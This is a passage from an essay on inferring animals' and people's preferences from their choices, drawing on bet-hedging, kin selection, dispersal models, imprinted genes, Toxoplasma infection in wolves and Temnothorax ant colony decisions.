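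Strategies with equal expected relative fitness can still have different futures. Suppose a small lineage in the 80/20 population always nests in the valley. Its expected relative fitness is 1, so its expected share of the population stays the same. But over ten generations it has about an 11% chance of meeting no rain and growing its share about ninefold, and an 89% chance of extinction. Sooner or later it will almost certainly die out. Yet an animal that maximised expected relative fitness would have no reason to choose the valley 80% of the time rather than always or never, so Grafen's measure explains why the population settles at 80/20 but not why each individual mixes.

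Grafen also denies that bet-hedging is any individual's goal. In his example, half of all years are wet and half are dry, and a mother divides her effort between young that survive only in wet years and young that survive only in dry ones. Suppose every mother in one lineage splits her effort evenly, while every mother in another flips a coin and puts all her effort into one kind. Each mother who flips a coin either succeeds completely or fails. But if her lineage is large, about half its mothers succeed each year, so it grows as fast as the lineage that splits. Selection therefore favours neither lineage, though an observer would probably call the mothers who split their effort cautious and the others reckless.

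Whether the plateau nesters lose anything depends on what is in their interest. Their expected share of the next generation is as large as anyone's, but their chance of having any young is 20%, against 80% in the valley. Grafen imagines that offspring produced for rare conditions may regret their poor chances, but thinks this is "exactly compensated by the extent of their relative triumph". A plateau nest in rain yields three offspring, the same as a valley nest in sun, so the triumph consists entirely of other animals' failure. It would not compensate an animal that wanted young but did not care how its neighbours fared.

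Biologists have good theoretical reasons to use relative fitness. Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen, in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, extended the approach to finite populations whose members differ in ways such as condition, and found that selection still acts only through expected fitness. But Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, argue that no single measure of fitness suits every model and question. In some small populations, for example, a rare gene's chance of spreading to every member predicts its success better than the geometric mean does. Biologists choose a measure because it predicts what selection will do, which is a poor reason to think the animal has that measure as a goal.

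### Distorted odds

McNamara's result has an equivalent form in which the animal cares only about its own number of offspring but uses the wrong odds. To find them, divide the true probability *p*(*s*) of each kind of weather *s* by *r̄*(*s*), the population's average number of offspring in that weather, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*\*(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*) / *r̄*(*s*)

In the 80/20 population, sun gives 0.8/2.4 and rain gives 0.2/0.6. Both equal one third, so the distorted odds are 50/50. An animal that believed these odds would expect 1.5 offspring from either site, so it would be indifferent between them. For the rabbits, whose true odds are even, the distorted odds make a snowless winter twice as likely as a snowy one. The distortion gives more weight to conditions in which the population does badly.

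Okasha points out that several economic theories of human choice have the same form, because they weight outcomes by something other than their probability. Economists developed these theories partly because people violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Experimenters have found similar violations in rats, which suggests to Okasha that the human and animal violations have a common evolutionary origin. He leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular patterns experimenters find.

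*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that selection favours pessimists, who give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. These pessimists weight an outcome by how it ranks for the individual, whereas McNamara's weights depend on how the population fares. In the nest example, a pessimist would give extra weight to rain when considering the valley and to sun when considering the plateau. It would still choose the valley, which succeeds more often, so ordinary pessimism cannot explain the plateau nests.

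McNamara's distorted odds are not much like a belief either. Suppose every animal can infer from a red sky that the chance of rain has risen from 20% to 50%. Grafen cites a 1995 result by Haccou and Iwasa that selection then favours maximising expected relative fitness given that information, so the best share in the valley falls from 80% to 50%. But the distorted odds are 50/50 both before and after the red sky, so the animals would change their behaviour while their supposed belief about the weather stayed the same.

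### A utility function for relative success

Expected utility theory can also fit the behaviour without false beliefs. *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences* (Curry, 2001) gives individuals a utility that depends on their number of offspring relative to the population's average. The value of an option then depends on what everyone else chooses, so the choice becomes a game. Curry shows that this game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and that selection favours this pattern.

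With this utility function, a successful nest is worth 5 in rain and 1.25 in sun. An observer who assumes self-interest would infer a four-to-one ratio, which is therefore correct if the animal wants to outdo the average but wrong if it just wants young.

Robson had argued that shared risk can make selection favour choices that violate expected utility theory, which seems to contradict Curry. Okasha explains that they define outcomes differently, Robson as numbers of offspring and Curry as those numbers relative to the average. Choices that look irrational under a coarse description of the outcomes often become consistent under a finer one.

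Okasha doubts that evolution could produce animals that want relative success. To act on that want, an animal would have to track how many offspring others were having, which he thinks is probably impossible for most organisms. He compares this with help between relatives, where evolution seems to have produced something similar by making people care about their kin. Under shared risk, the best evolution can produce may be animals that want offspring, or things that lead to them such as food and sex, even if animals that wanted relative success would do better.

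*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* gives a reason to be less sceptical. It argues that having a separate rule for every new kind of interaction may be such a burden that selection favours agents that consistently maximise one utility function, possibly one that takes account of others. This might apply to animals with varied social lives. But an animal that nests once and cannot predict the weather doesn't need a utility function, only an inherited rule that picks one option with 80% probability and the other with 20%.

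### Which observations would separate the descriptions?

An observer who sees 80% of the animals nest in the valley and 20% on the plateau can describe them in at least three ways:

- They want offspring of their own but make errors. For example, if they chose each site in proportion to its average yield, 2.4 and 0.6, the result would be exactly 80/20.
- They want more offspring than the average and choose correctly.
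- They want offspring of their own but believe that rain is as likely as sun.

Errors may have evolutionary causes other than shared risk. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) simulated animals whose fitness depended on predicting the next symbol in a repeating string. They wanted to find the cognitive limits that would lead some species to match probabilities while others always choose the better option.

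Changing the animals' circumstances could distinguish between the three descriptions, but recording more choices of the same kind would not. The table also includes the inherited coin, which involves neither wants nor beliefs about the weather.

| Description | Others move until half nest on the plateau | Each nest gets its own weather | Stakes rise for everyone | Forecast of rain, when accuracy pays |
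|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants own offspring, makes errors | No change | No change | Fewer plateau nests | About 20% |
| Wants more than the average | Always valley | Always valley | No change | 20% |
| Believes the odds are even | No change | No change | No change | 50% |
| Inherited coin | No change | No change | No change | None |

Moving the neighbours is informative because it doesn't change the animal's own odds. If half the population nests on the plateau, the average is 1.5 offspring in either weather, so offspring raised in rain no longer add more to relative success. An animal that wants relative success should then always choose the valley.

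The table assumes that the false belief stays fixed. If it changed with the population's behaviour as McNamara's formula requires, an animal with distorted beliefs would make the same nest choices as one that wanted relative success, however the experimenter rearranged the neighbours. Only a separate measure of belief, such as the forecast, could distinguish the two animals. An experimenter could ask people for a forecast, but with other animals would need some other behaviour that depends on the chance of rain and not on how the neighbours fare.

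The experiment with boxes and a laser was a test of this sort, since it changed who shared the participants' luck but not their own odds. Participants became slightly more cautious, which is hard to explain by fixed errors or beliefs. A desire for relative success would explain the change, because earnings are worth more when the others have lost theirs. A rule of thumb to take more care when everyone faces the same danger would also explain it.

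### Why a fitting utility function proves little

An observer needs such tests because a utility function that fits the behaviour is often easy to construct. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, model animals that sacrifice themselves for their neighbours with some probability. They calculate how strongly selection raises or lowers that probability at each of its possible values, then integrate the result. This gives a quantity the animals appear to maximise, but its terms have no clear biological meaning. Lehmann and Rousset call such descriptions formally correct but unattractive. For a single trait like this one, the same procedure would produce a quantity to maximise whichever way selection pushed.

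Several utility functions can also fit the same behaviour while implying different wants. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, discusses two that fit the simplest model of help between relatives. In the first, the animal cares about its relative's offspring. In the second, it does not, but it considers how it would fare if its partner acted as it does. Both predict help exactly when *rb* > *c*. Paternotte argues that it is hard to rule out either in advance as something an agent could care about, since economists already use utility functions that include regret and social norms.

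A different game can still distinguish these two. In one of Paternotte's examples, partners get 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing if they choose differently. When partners have a relatedness of one quarter, as half-siblings do, selection favours H once more than 22% of the population chooses it. The function without concern for relatives gives the same threshold. Animals that maximised their own payoff plus a quarter of their partner's would prefer H only once more than 33% of the population chose it.

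If an observer could find a utility function that fits an animal's behaviour whether or not the animal has the want the function describes, then finding one is no evidence of that want. Curry's function would fit plants that mixed their germination times in the growth-optimal proportions, but we would not conclude from this that a seed wants to outdo its neighbours.

Many economists would not see this as a problem, because on the orthodox view that Okasha describes, a utility function represents an agent's preferences and does not explain them. Okasha retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who can have either one copy of a book or a coin flip for three copies or none. The gambler takes the single copy, and a utility theorist concludes that he is averse to risk. The gambler protests that he takes risks for a living and has no use for a second copy. Offering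 him the same gamble in cash would help to show who was right.

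## Kin and genes: dangerous dispersal, help to relatives and conflict inside the body

When a population experiences the same weather, an animal's neighbours matter because they succeed and fail along with it. They also matter when they are relatives, because they may carry copies of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, a gene for helping a relative will spread when the relative's gain (*b*), weighted by relatedness (*r*), exceeds the helper's loss (*c*).

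Lehmann and Rousset retrace how Hamilton reached this result. Suppose 10% of a population carries the gene and every animal has one full sibling as a neighbour. Half of the carriers' siblings have the gene from the same ancestor, and 10% of the other half have it by chance, so 55% of carriers have a helpful sibling. Among non-carriers the figure is 5%. This gap of 50 percentage points stays the same however common the gene is. On average, carriers receive 0.5*b* more than non-carriers and lose *c* by helping.

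A gene can satisfy the rule and still leave the population worse off. Suppose it makes an animal take food from a full sibling, so that the taker gains one offspring and the sibling loses 1.5. The rule halves the sibling's loss to 0.75, so the gene spreads even though each theft leaves the pair with half an offspring fewer in total.

### Why half the young should leave home

Competition between siblings can make it worthwhile for a parent to send its young into danger. Hamilton and May (1977), in *Dispersal in stable habitats*, showed that this holds even where the environment never changes and other sites are no better than the one the young leave. In the simplest version of their model, the habitat has many sites, each with room for one adult. Every adult produces the same large number of young and then dies. A share *v* of the young leave, and each leaver survives the journey with probability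 *p* and lands at a random site. All the young at a site then have an equal chance of winning it.

To find the stable share, suppose that every parent sends away a share *v* except one, which sends away *u*. At that parent's own site, the 1 − *u* that stay compete with *pv* arrivals from elsewhere. At other sites, its surviving leavers compete in a crowd of 1 − *v* + *pv*. The expected number of sites its young win is therefore

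*W*(*u*) = (1 − *u*)/(1 − *u* + *pv*) + *pu*/(1 − *v* + *pv*).

The share *v* is stable if the odd parent can do no better than to copy it, which means that the slope of *W* must be zero at *u* = *v*. The slope there is

−*pv*/(1 − *v* + *pv*)² + *p*/(1 − *v* + *pv*),

and it is zero when *v* = 1 − *v* + *pv*, or *v* = 1/(2 − *p*). Nearly all the young should leave if the journey is safe. As the journey becomes deadlier the share falls, but never below one half.

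With *p* = 0.2, the stable share of young that leave is about 56%. If each parent has 90 young, 50 leave and 40 stay. Ten of the leavers survive, so every site has 40 natives and 10 arrivals. A youngster that stays has a 1 in 50 chance of winning a site, and one that leaves has a 1 in 250 chance. But four-fifths of a stayer's rivals are its siblings, so if it wins, the family would probably have won the site anyway. Staying therefore adds only about 1/250 of a site to the family's expected total, the same as leaving. A parent that kept all 90 at home would win 0.9 sites on average, so its lineage would shrink by a tenth each generation.

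The population gains nothing from the 40 deaths per family during dispersal, since every site would still have an adult if no offspring left. Hamilton and May noted that the stable strategy is not the best for the population.

The model's sites are identical, and the model doesn't require the young to enjoy anything. But a leaver has a fifth of a stayer's chance, so an observer who assumed that the young choose for their own sake would have to conclude either that a distant site is worth about five times as much as the one at home or that the young enjoy dangerous exploration.

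The young may not decide whether to leave. The derivation assumes that the parent's genes determine who leaves. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict and the Evolution of Dispersal Distance*, Starrfelt and Kokko (2010) point out that this is realistic for plants, because the mother's tissue surrounds the seed and affects how far it travels. In most mobile animals, the offspring's own genes are more likely to control dispersal, though some parents evict their young.

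The difference is large when the journey is dangerous. A mother is equally related to all her young, but for each of them, a site won by a full sibling counts half as much as its own. If an offspring stays, it takes at most one site from a sibling for each site it wins, which cancels at most half of its gain. If it leaves when *p* = 0.2, it loses 80% of its chances of winning a site. Selection therefore favours staying when the offspring control dispersal, but sending 56% of the brood away when the mother does. Even when 80% survive the journey, the stable share is about 65% under the offspring's control and 83% under the mother's.

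Starrfelt and Kokko simulated dispersal across a grid of habitable and barren patches, using thousands of combinations of settings. The young almost always evolved to travel shorter distances when their own genes controlled the distance than when a parent's genes did. So an evicted youngster might want to stay, and an observer who recorded only its departure would mistake the parent's choice for the youngster's.

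Differences between families can also mislead. Kisdi (2016) analysed a variant of the model in which selection can always maintain two types. One never leaves, and the other leaves with a probability between one half and Hamilton and May's value. At *p* = 0.2, an observer would see some families that always stay and others in which 50–56% leave, and might call the first timid and the second adventurous.

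### A gift to a sibling

Help between relatives looks easier to interpret, because a person who helps a sibling probably cares about that sibling. Suppose a woman gives up 1 unit of payoff so that her brother gains 3, and an observer wants to know why. If payoffs are measured in offspring, Hamilton's rule favours the gift, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1.

She may care about her brother's payoff. If she puts a weight of 1 on her own payoff and *a* on his, she gives when 3*a* > 1. Her giving is therefore consistent with any *a* above 1/3. The weight could equal their relatedness, but it could also be 0.4, or even 2, which would mean she values his payoff more than her own.

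Or she may have the other motive from Paternotte's comparison and consider how she would fare if her brother acted as she does. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull call such an agent *homo moralis*. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) defines it as an agent who values a strategy at the payoff it would bring her if each other person switched to the same strategy with probability κ. She is purely self-interested at κ = 0 and fully Kantian at κ = 1, when she does whatever would be best for her if everyone did the same. If either sibling might turn out to be the one who can give, a policy of giving lowers her payoff by 1 when she can give and, in her imagined scenario, raises it by 3 with probability κ when he can, so she gives when κ is above 1/3.

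She may also be following a simple rule, such as helping anyone she grew up with. She would then not need to put any weight on her brother's payoff or think about what he would do.

An evolutionary argument supports Alger and Weibull's motive. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarises their 2013 theorem that evolution leads to a κ equal to the assortativity of matching. Assortativity is the probability that a carrier of a trait meets another carrier, minus the probability that a non-carrier meets a carrier. For an inherited trait in full siblings it is one half, the gap between the 55% and the 5% above. When strangers meet at random it is zero, and selection favours self-interest. The reasoning resembles Hamilton's. If carriers of a rare preference share it with half their partners, the preference that spreads is the one that works best when the partner acts the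 same way half the time.

Observing more of the woman's gifts, while varying how much her brother receives for each unit she gives, would not identify her motive. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) explain in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* that choices about how much to give cannot separate concern for others from Kantian morality. If the experimenter multiplies each gift by *m*, people with either motive give once their weight exceeds 1/*m*. A sister who starts giving when *m* passes 2 has a weight of one half, but the observer cannot tell whether she puts that weight on her brother's gain or on an imagined world in which he copies her.

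### Games that separate the motives

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer as both motives here because the cost of a gift does not depend on what the other person does. The economist Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1995 that the rule needs modifying for games in general, as Robson (2001) notes in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. Games in which payoffs depend on both players' choices can also distinguish the two motives, as Paternotte's example with half-siblings did.

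In one of van Leeuwen and Alger's trust games, the first player can decline to invest, which gives both players 30 points. If the first player invests, the second can keep the money, which leaves the first with 10 and the second with 90, or give some back, so that both get *R*. Each person is equally likely to play either role and decides in advance what to do in both.

Consider someone who is sure that the other player would keep the money. If she cares only about how the points end up, the size of *R* should not affect her decision to invest, because she expects never to see it. If she has a Kantian motive and would give the money back herself, *R* matters, because both players would get it if the other acted as she does. Investing costs her 20 points when she moves first, which is 10 on average over the two roles. In the imagined game against a copy of herself, it raises her payoff from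 30 to *R*. If she doesn't mind ending up behind, she invests when

κ(*R* − 30) > 10(1 − κ).

With *R* = 50 this requires a κ above 1/3, and with *R* = 70 a κ above 1/5. A person with a κ of 0.25 should therefore switch from declining to investing when *R* rises from 50 to 70. Someone who follows a rule of always or never trusting would not switch.

This test works only if the experimenter knows what people expect of each other, since anyone might invest after becoming more hopeful about what others will do. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore asked participants for both choices and expectations, and paid them for accurate expectations as well as for their results in the games. The 136 participants at Tilburg University each played 18 games: six trust games, six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, and six ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other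 can refuse it. Van Leeuwen and Alger used these answers to estimate three weights for each person: dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead, and κ.

Among the 112 people whose estimates were of reasonable size, the median κ was 0.10, and values ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted these people into two types, about 62% disliked both being ahead and being behind, and the other 38% disliked only being behind. Both types had a κ of 0.10. No purely selfish type appeared, and adding a taste for returning kindness or unkindness to the model hardly changed κ.

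These figures depend heavily on what the model assumes about risk. The main analysis treated people as indifferent to risk, although 83% chose cautiously in a separate lottery task. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that each extra point is worth less than the last, the κ of a single representative person doubled to 0.20, and the dislike of being ahead fell from 0.24 to about zero. Under this assumption, about 41% of people seemed to enjoy being ahead, and the model fitted the data better. An equal offer in the ultimatum game can come from fairness or from fear of refusal, so if a model leaves out caution, some of that caution will look like fairness.

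Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, tried to change how easily the Kantian thought comes to mind. One person in each pair could gain by imposing a loss on the other, like a seller who passes off a defective product. The roles were always random. In half of the decisions, people chose before learning their role, knowing they could end up in either. In the other half, the experimenters told them that they were the one deciding. People took the selfish option significantly less often when they chose before learning their role.

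A Kantian motive predicts this, but a reminder of the other role could also work by arousing sympathy. People also took the selfish option more often when the instructions were worded as a sale to a buyer than when the wording was neutral, even though the payoffs were the same. The estimated weights differed between the two wordings, sometimes by a lot, so a weight from one setting may poorly predict what the same person will do in another.

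Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe add that a Kantian motive has much the same mathematical effect as a false belief that one's own choice influences the other person's. An observer needs a separate measure of belief to tell the two apart, as with the nesting animals and their distorted odds.

None of these experiments shows that kin selection produced the motive. The experimenters paired strangers at random, and the theorem predicts a κ of zero for such pairs. The positive estimates might reflect a motive left over from a past in which people mostly dealt with relatives, or one that comes from upbringing. An experiment with siblings, half-siblings and strangers would test the theory more directly, because it predicts a different κ for each.

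### Genes that disagree about relatives

Hamilton's rule has so far given one answer for each animal, but it can give two for imprinted genes. An imprinted gene is active or silent depending on which parent it came from, so natural selection can shape the copies inherited from the mother and the father differently. The evolutionary biologist David Haig proposed that imprinting evolved because the two copies have different chances of being present in a given relative.

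Take a child whose mother has a second child by another man. A gene that the first child got from its mother has a one-half chance of being in the half-sibling too, while a gene from its father has no chance, assuming that the two men are unrelated. The usual relatedness of half-siblings, one quarter, is the average of the two. If the first child can pay 1 to give the half-sibling 3, the rule gives these results:

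| Gene in the first child | Chance that the half-sibling has it | Value of the gift to the gene | Does selection favour giving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active only when from the mother | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Active only when from the father | 0 | 0 | No |
| Active from either parent | 1/4 | 0.75 | No |

The same difference applies to taking from relatives. A fetus that draws more food from its mother may leave her with less for later children, who might have another father. Genes active only when inherited from the father should therefore increase growth, and genes active only when inherited from the mother should restrain it. In a well-known example from mice, the gene for a growth factor called IGF2 is active in the fetus mainly when inherited from the father, and the gene for a receptor that removes the factor is active mainly when inherited from the mother.

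Imprinted genes also affect appetite, which is more relevant to an observer of behaviour. Children with Prader–Willi syndrome lack working copies of several genes that are normally active only when inherited from the father. As newborns they suck weakly, which fits Haig's theory, because the father's copies should favour taking more from the mother. Later in childhood, however, they become insatiably hungry. The theory can explain this only with a further assumption, such as that a child who eats more solid food demands less of its mother.

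Genes can also come into conflict because they reach the next generation by different routes. Wilson, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's book of that name, discusses plants whose mitochondria make them male-sterile. Mitochondria, which are small structures inside cells, have their own genes, and these plants pass those genes on through seeds but not through pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops the plant from making pollen can therefore spread even though the plant can no longer reproduce as a male. Okasha concludes that male sterility can be a goal, in his metaphorical sense, of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

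Wilson objects that biologists can sometimes still describe a whole organism as an agent when its genes conflict. Red fire ant workers that carry one variant of the gene Gp-9 kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. The killing helps copies of the variant, but whole ants carry it out. In Wilson's view, organisms and people can be agents without being fully unified.

The description of the whole ant is more useful for inferring preferences. "Attacks queens with this smell" predicts what a worker will do next, and an experimenter can test it by changing the smell. If the worker instead wanted to spread its variant of Gp-9, it would kill a queen that lacked the variant but smelled as if she had it, and the evidence gives no reason to expect that.

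### Parasites and risk-taking

A behaviour can also help genes that belong to another organism. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats and their relatives. Infected rodents may approach the smell of cat urine instead of avoiding it. If a cat then eats the rodent, the parasite can complete its life cycle. An observer who assumed that the behaviour served the rodent's own ends would conclude that the rodent likes cats.

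In *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022) looked for the parasite's effects on wolves in Yellowstone National Park, where it also infects cougars. They tested blood from 229 wolves caught between 2000 and 2020, and about 27% of the tests were positive. They compared the results with records of which wolves left their pack, became pack leaders or came within ten metres of people or vehicles.

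Infected wolves had about 11.7 times the odds of leaving their pack that uninfected wolves had, after allowing for sex, part of the park and length of observation. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean infected wolves were 11.7 times as likely to leave. According to the model, an infected male had a 50% chance of having left after six months of observation, and an uninfected male after 21 months. The odds of becoming a leader were 46 times higher in infected wolves.

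Both estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for leaving runs from about 1.3 to 100 times the odds, and the interval for leadership runs from no effect to about 2,000 times the odds. Meyer and colleagues found no clear link between infection and approaching people, though only 27 wolves had done so. Infected wolves were also no more likely than others to be killed by humans or die in fights with other wolves, although more such deaths might be expected if infected wolves took more risks of every kind.

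The method raises a more serious doubt, because part of the apparent effect of infection may be an effect of age. Meyer and colleagues counted an infected wolf's behaviour from its test onwards, but an uninfected wolf's behaviour only from six months of age until its test. A pup that tested negative at nine months therefore contributed three months of records, from an age at which few wolves leave or lead a pack, while a pup that tested positive at the same age contributed the rest of its life. The models for leaving and leadership allowed for the length of these periods but not for the wolf's age.

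A later review, *Toxoplasma gondii in Wild Cervids and Wild Canids*, also warns against treating the wolf result as proof that the parasite manipulates its hosts, because age, habitat and exposure to cougars might explain it. Comparing the same wolves before and after infection would be more convincing. Meyer and colleagues tested 25 wolves more than once, but that is a small sample for detecting changes.

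Even if infection makes wolves bolder, this may not benefit the parasite. Wolves often find more chances to breed after leaving their pack, and pack leaders are the most likely to reproduce, so some infected wolves could gain from the change. Meyer and colleagues suggest that infected wolves may lead their packs into cougar country, which would benefit the parasite, but they did not test this. The effect on wolves might also be a by-product of changes that evolved because they benefited the parasite in rodents.

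Laboratory studies suggest how infection could affect preferences. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction* reviews experiments in which infected rodents accepted a greater risk of losing a reward. Extra testosterone alone had the same effect, and infection raises testosterone, so the parasite may act through the mechanisms the animal normally uses to weigh risks. But infected rats that competed freely in an outdoor enclosure explored more without gaining status or mates. A study of women found no significant link between infection and financial risk-taking.

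### Is there one utility function to infer?

An individual can have a single utility function even when its genes conflict. Suppose a child can help a half-sibling, and the gene copies from the child's mother and father have equal and constant influence on the child. The child might then weight the half-sibling's payoff at one quarter, refusing to give up 1 so that the half-sibling gains 3 but agreeing if the half-sibling gains 5. An observer could infer the weight by varying the size of the half-sibling's gain. That weight would describe the child correctly, even though selection favours a weight of one half in one set of imprinted genes and zero in the other.

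The inference fails if the balance of influence shifts. Suppose the child's weight on the half-sibling is one half after a meal and zero before it. After the meal, the child will give up 1 unit so that the half-sibling gains 3, but before it the child will refuse to give up 1 unit even if the half-sibling would gain 10. No single weight fits both choices. The observer can add hunger to the utility function, which is a real improvement if hunger also predicts new choices. But an observer who added a new circumstance after every contradiction could fit any record of choices. Such shifts need not come from genetic conflict, since hunger could also change the priorities of a child whose genes all had the same relatives.

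The method fails for some people in real data. Van Leeuwen and Alger left 24 of their 136 participants out of the main results because at least one of their estimated weights was implausibly large. They suggest that these people either used a decision rule outside the model or chose too erratically for any utility function to explain. A program that must return a utility function for everyone would return one for these people too.

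A utility function can still save an animal that faces many kinds of choice from needing a separate rule for each. In Robson's comparison, an animal that must choose correctly between any two of 20 options needs either 190 instructions, one for each pair, or 20 values and a rule to pick the higher one. Values also let an animal respond well to combinations that its ancestors never met. All of its genes benefit from this, whichever parent they came from.

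A utility function is less useful for a choice an animal makes only once in its life than for one it makes repeatedly, so an observer should be more confident that a utility function guides the animal's choices of food than that one guides its departure from its birthplace.

An infection can also change an animal's preferences partway through the record of its behaviour. If *Toxoplasma* makes a rat more tolerant of risk, the rat may have one consistent set of preferences before infection and another afterwards. A program that pooled the two periods would compute an average that fits neither. Splitting the record at the date of infection could recover both sets, but anyone looking after the rat would still have to decide which set to act on.

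## When the colony or the group is the decision maker

A parasite or a conflict between genes can make a single animal's preferences inconsistent. An ant colony, by contrast, can choose more consistently than the individuals in it. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested this in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* with *Temnothorax* ants, which live in hollow acorns and rock crevices and have to move when the nest breaks.

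### Lone ants, whole colonies and a decoy

These ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances, so an experimenter can make the choice hard by offering nest A, which is dark but has a wider entrance, and nest B, which has a narrow entrance but is bright. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment by Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt in which 26 colonies split about equally between two such nests.

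The experimenters then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the first two. One decoy resembled B but was even brighter. Under what Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, call the regularity principle, adding an inferior third option should not change a preference between the first two. A colony that had valued A and B equally should therefore still do so. Edwards and Pratt expected the colonies to violate this principle, as honeybees, hummingbirds and people often do, but the decoys had no effect.

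Sasaki and Pratt gave the same problem to isolated ants and to intact colonies. The colonies were again consistent, but the lone ants changed their preference with the decoy. Sulis (2023), in *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics*, reports that the lone ants chose A and B equally often without a decoy, preferred A when the decoy was dark with a very wide entrance, and preferred B when the decoy resembled B.

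A simple way of comparing nests would have this effect. Suppose an ant gives a nest one point for each feature on which it beats another nest and subtracts one for each on which it loses. If A and B are the only options, both score 0. Now add a decoy as dark as A but with a wider entrance. A rises to 1 because it ties with the decoy on darkness and beats it on the entrance. B stays at 0 because it beats the decoy on the entrance but loses to it on darkness.

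No fixed values for A and B can describe the lone ant's choices, because A would have to be worth more when one decoy is present and B when the other is. Equal values describe the colonies' choices well. An observer who inferred a utility function from each set of choices would therefore get a better fit for the colony, even though no ant in it has to hold those values.

However, an ant worker rarely makes such decisions alone, and selection has not shaped workers to maximise their fitness as single animals (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*). The inconsistency that workers show when alone may have done very little harm to their ancestors' colonies.

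### How recruitment replaces comparison

*Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a colony reaches its decision through recruitment. A scout that finds an acceptable site leads a nestmate there, a slow procedure called a tandem run. The nestmate inspects the site herself and may then start recruiting too. Ants recruit faster to better sites, so their numbers grow faster there. Once enough ants are present (a quorum), the scouts switch from leading nestmates to carrying them and the brood, which is much quicker.

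Suppose one scout finds a good site at the same moment that another finds a poor one. The number of ants then doubles every 10 minutes at the good site and every 20 minutes at the poor one, and the quorum is 16. The good site reaches the quorum after 40 minutes, when the poor one has only four ants. The colony has chosen the better site, though each ant may have seen only one site.

This also explains why decoys don't sway colonies. A decoy may attract a few scouts, but if each ant judges only the site she is standing in, the decoy doesn't change how fast ants recruit to A or B. Feinerman and Korman add that a colony often finishes choosing before individual ants have visited enough nests to be misled by a decoy, as a lone ant can be.

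Elva Robinson and colleagues at the University of Bristol (2009) fitted rock ants with tiny radio tags and gave them a poor nest nearby and a good one nine times further away. The colonies moved to the good nest, which the researchers concluded they could do without ants studying all the options. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a model in which each ant either accepts a site and recruits to it or rejects it and keeps searching is enough to reproduce the colonies' choices. Ants can compare sites, as the lone ones did, so the model shows only that colonies do not need them to.

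### Slow choices and easy choices

Comparing nests also takes effort. Science News reported that lone ants choosing among four good and four poor nests picked a good one 50% of the time, no better than chance. Whole colonies did as well with eight nests as with two, and each ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik measured how long lone ants and colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* took to choose a nest when offered one with a small entrance, one with a large entrance, or both. Lone ants took longer with both nests than with one, but colonies were faster with both. Lone ants and colonies were about equally accurate, with lone ants choosing the worse nest in about 16% of cases and colonies in about 18%.

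A race between the sites would explain the colonies' speed. Suppose a colony offered one site takes either 60 or 120 minutes to move in, with equal probability, for an average of 90. A colony that has two such sites and recruits to them independently moves when the first is ready. Both are slow only a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 75 minutes. In a race, a poor site should also beat a good one only when recruitment to it happens to be unusually fast. Colonies that chose the poor nest over the good one were indeed significantly quicker than colonies that had only the poor nest.

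*Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that isolated rock ants took longer to choose between two similar nests than between two less similar ones, whereas colonies chose faster when the nests were similar. The colonies' pattern makes more sense, since choosing the worse of two similar nests does little harm. But *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* found that colonies of a related species took about the same time whichever nests they were choosing between, so the effect may not be general.

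Given these results, treating hesitation as a sign that two options are close in value works for lone rock ants but would give the wrong answer for their colonies.

Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, asked ants to choose the darker of two nests and varied the difference in brightness. Colonies were more accurate than lone ants when the difference was small, but less accurate when it was large. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that lone ants were right 90% of the time on the easiest choices, while colonies never did better than 80%.

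The example with the 16-ant quorum shows how a colony can choose the worse site. If a scout finds the poor site 50 minutes before another finds the good one, the poor site reaches its quorum at minute 80, while the good site would have reached it at minute 90. The ants at the poor site start moving the colony without knowing that a much better site exists, whereas a lone ant that visited both would almost certainly notice the difference.

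In many models of behaviour, the odds of choosing the better option measure how much the chooser cares. On the easiest choices, the odds are 9 to 1 for a lone ant and 4 to 1 for a colony. In the most common model, strength of preference is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so an observer would conclude that colonies care about 63% as much about darkness as lone ants do. On the hardest choices, the observer would conclude that colonies care more. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the odds differ due to how lone ants and colonies choose rather than what they want.

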